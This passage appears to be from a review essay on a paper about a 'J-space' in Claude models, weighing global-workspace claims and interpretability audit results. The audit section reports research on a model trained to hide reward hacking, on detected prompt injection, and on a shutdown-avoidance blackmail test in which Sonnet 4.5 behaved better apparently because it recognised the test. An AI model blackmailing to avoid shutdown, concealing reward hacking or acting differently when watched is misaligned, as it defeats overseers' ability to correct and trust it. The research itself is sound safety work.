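Dehaene and Naccache regard the paper as a landmark, partly because the J-space emerged through training without anyone designing it. They also helped create the theory that the paper would support. In their first draft, they named ignition as the main thing still missing and proposed testing for it by showing a multimodal model the same image at increasing contrast. Activity in early layers should rise gradually, while the representation in the J-space should switch on at a threshold. At that threshold, repeated runs should split into two groups, with the representation either present or absent. Holding one concept should also make it harder for another to enter.

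Gurnee's team then ran a version with words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A,

where α runs from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from country B to country A as α increased. From about the start of the workspace, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and even the most ambiguous mixtures usually ended up near one country or the other.

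The result matches the prediction about early and late layers, and the team first measured it without the J-lens, which partly answers Hoel. But the whole activation jumped, and the part inside the J-space became sharp only somewhat sooner. Many networks may settle on one reading of an ambiguous input, whether or not they have a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues cite a study by Janiak and colleagues that found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers. A better test would check whether any content outside the J-space changes gradually in the same layers.

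The evidence for competition is also modest. Models could hold two concepts at once, though they were worse at arithmetic while holding a concept. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that capacity is limited but that nobody yet knows whether the limits resemble human ones.

They also suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the concept of France from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it mistakenly named France about five times as often. The theory links conscious access to overriding an automatic response, so this result is better evidence for the analogy than another successful report would be.

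### A set, a stream or a workspace

The third commentary is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations, a privileged set, are available for report and reasoning. The next is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

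They find strong support for the set. But a set is compatible with independent mechanisms, such as one that makes representations available for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The evidence for a stream is suggestive. Some attention heads copy J-space content between positions particularly well, and when the researchers switched off the top 1% of them, the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off random heads did not cause a similar drop. But the heads' scores are averages, so each head might handle only a fragment of the J-space. Nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space.

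The doubts about the full workspace are more basic. In the theory, broadcast means sending information to every module. A language model may consist of many overlapping circuits instead of modules, in which case it isn't clear what broadcast would mean. The paper shows that J-space content has a broad influence, which is a weaker property. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the name "global workspace", but a reader who knows the theory could easily infer more from it than the experiments show.

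They also distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the true workspace that the J-space may approximate. The J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so a model's concept of a sheepdog might be in the W-space but not in the J-space. The distinction is plausible, but it gives defenders an easy reply to any failed experiment, as with the number words. Defenders can use that reply fairly if they also say how to find the W-space and what it should do that the J-space doesn't.

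### Usefulness for audits

The pragmatic claim doesn't depend on any of this. The J-lens is easy to apply, and it has revealed things people might not have thought to look for. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received made-up search results about Anthropic and ignored them in its reply. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model read the results, suggesting that it had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of that explanation at first. Researchers had trained another model to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. In that model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?". The words didn't appear in the comparison model, and the logit lens didn't show them.

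Another experiment used a test in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 0 of 180 runs. After the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it did so in 13, and the share of runs in which it mentioned being in a test fell from 71% to 3%. They took this as evidence that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that the removal may instead have changed the model's behaviour by stopping it from writing such words, since what it writes affects what it does next. He doubts that this explains everything, because the model never attempted blackmail before the removal, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

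In all of these cases, somebody looked at a list of words and saw a connection. Nanda expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and expects many of the suggestions to be false alarms. Counting the false alarms would require auditors who don't know which models have something hidden in them.

### The completed assessment

The table follows the review form, shortened to one line per claim. The percentages are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and another assessor could reasonably choose figures 10 or 20 points higher or lower for most of them.

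| Claim | Strongest evidence | Best rival | Confidence | Next decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific: Claude models store some unspoken steps along directions close to J-lens vectors, and use them | Swaps redirect 54% to 70% of two-step answers, and act earlier than swaps of the answer | The model combines associations in parallel | 90% | An outside team repeats the swaps on questions whose step and answer are not linearly related |
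| The same is true of language models in general | Multilingual swaps on Qwen | It depends on a model's size or training | 60% | Harder multi-step questions on several open models, with answer swaps as a control |
| Flexible tasks need the J-space and routine ones don't | Language and line-length swaps; removal of J-space content | Damage affects harder tasks first | 65% | Sort new tasks beforehand, and look for damage elsewhere with the opposite effect |
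| Language models generally have three sharp blocks of layers | CKA and other statistics in Sonnet 4.5 | Gradual change, or several bands | 15% | Fix a rule for the boundaries and apply it to models that played no part in choosing it |
| Entry to the J-space is competitive and all or none | Mixed country names; some interference between tasks | Networks generally settle on one reading | 35% | Graded images, checking whether other content in the same layers stays gradual |
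| Methodological: the J-lens finds unspoken steps better than the logit lens | It works in earlier layers and found the hidden objective | The advantage is small in late layers and for some uses | 85% | Compare both on models with known, planted intermediate steps |
| Pragmatic: the J-lens helps auditors find hypotheses | The prompt injection and the hidden objective | People see connections in hindsight | 75% | A blind audit that counts false alarms |
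| Philosophical: the J-space is a global workspace in the theory's full sense | Broad influence on later components; the test of avoiding a named concept | Efficient reuse of readable directions | 10% | Define the modules of a transformer, then check whether J-space content reaches all of them |
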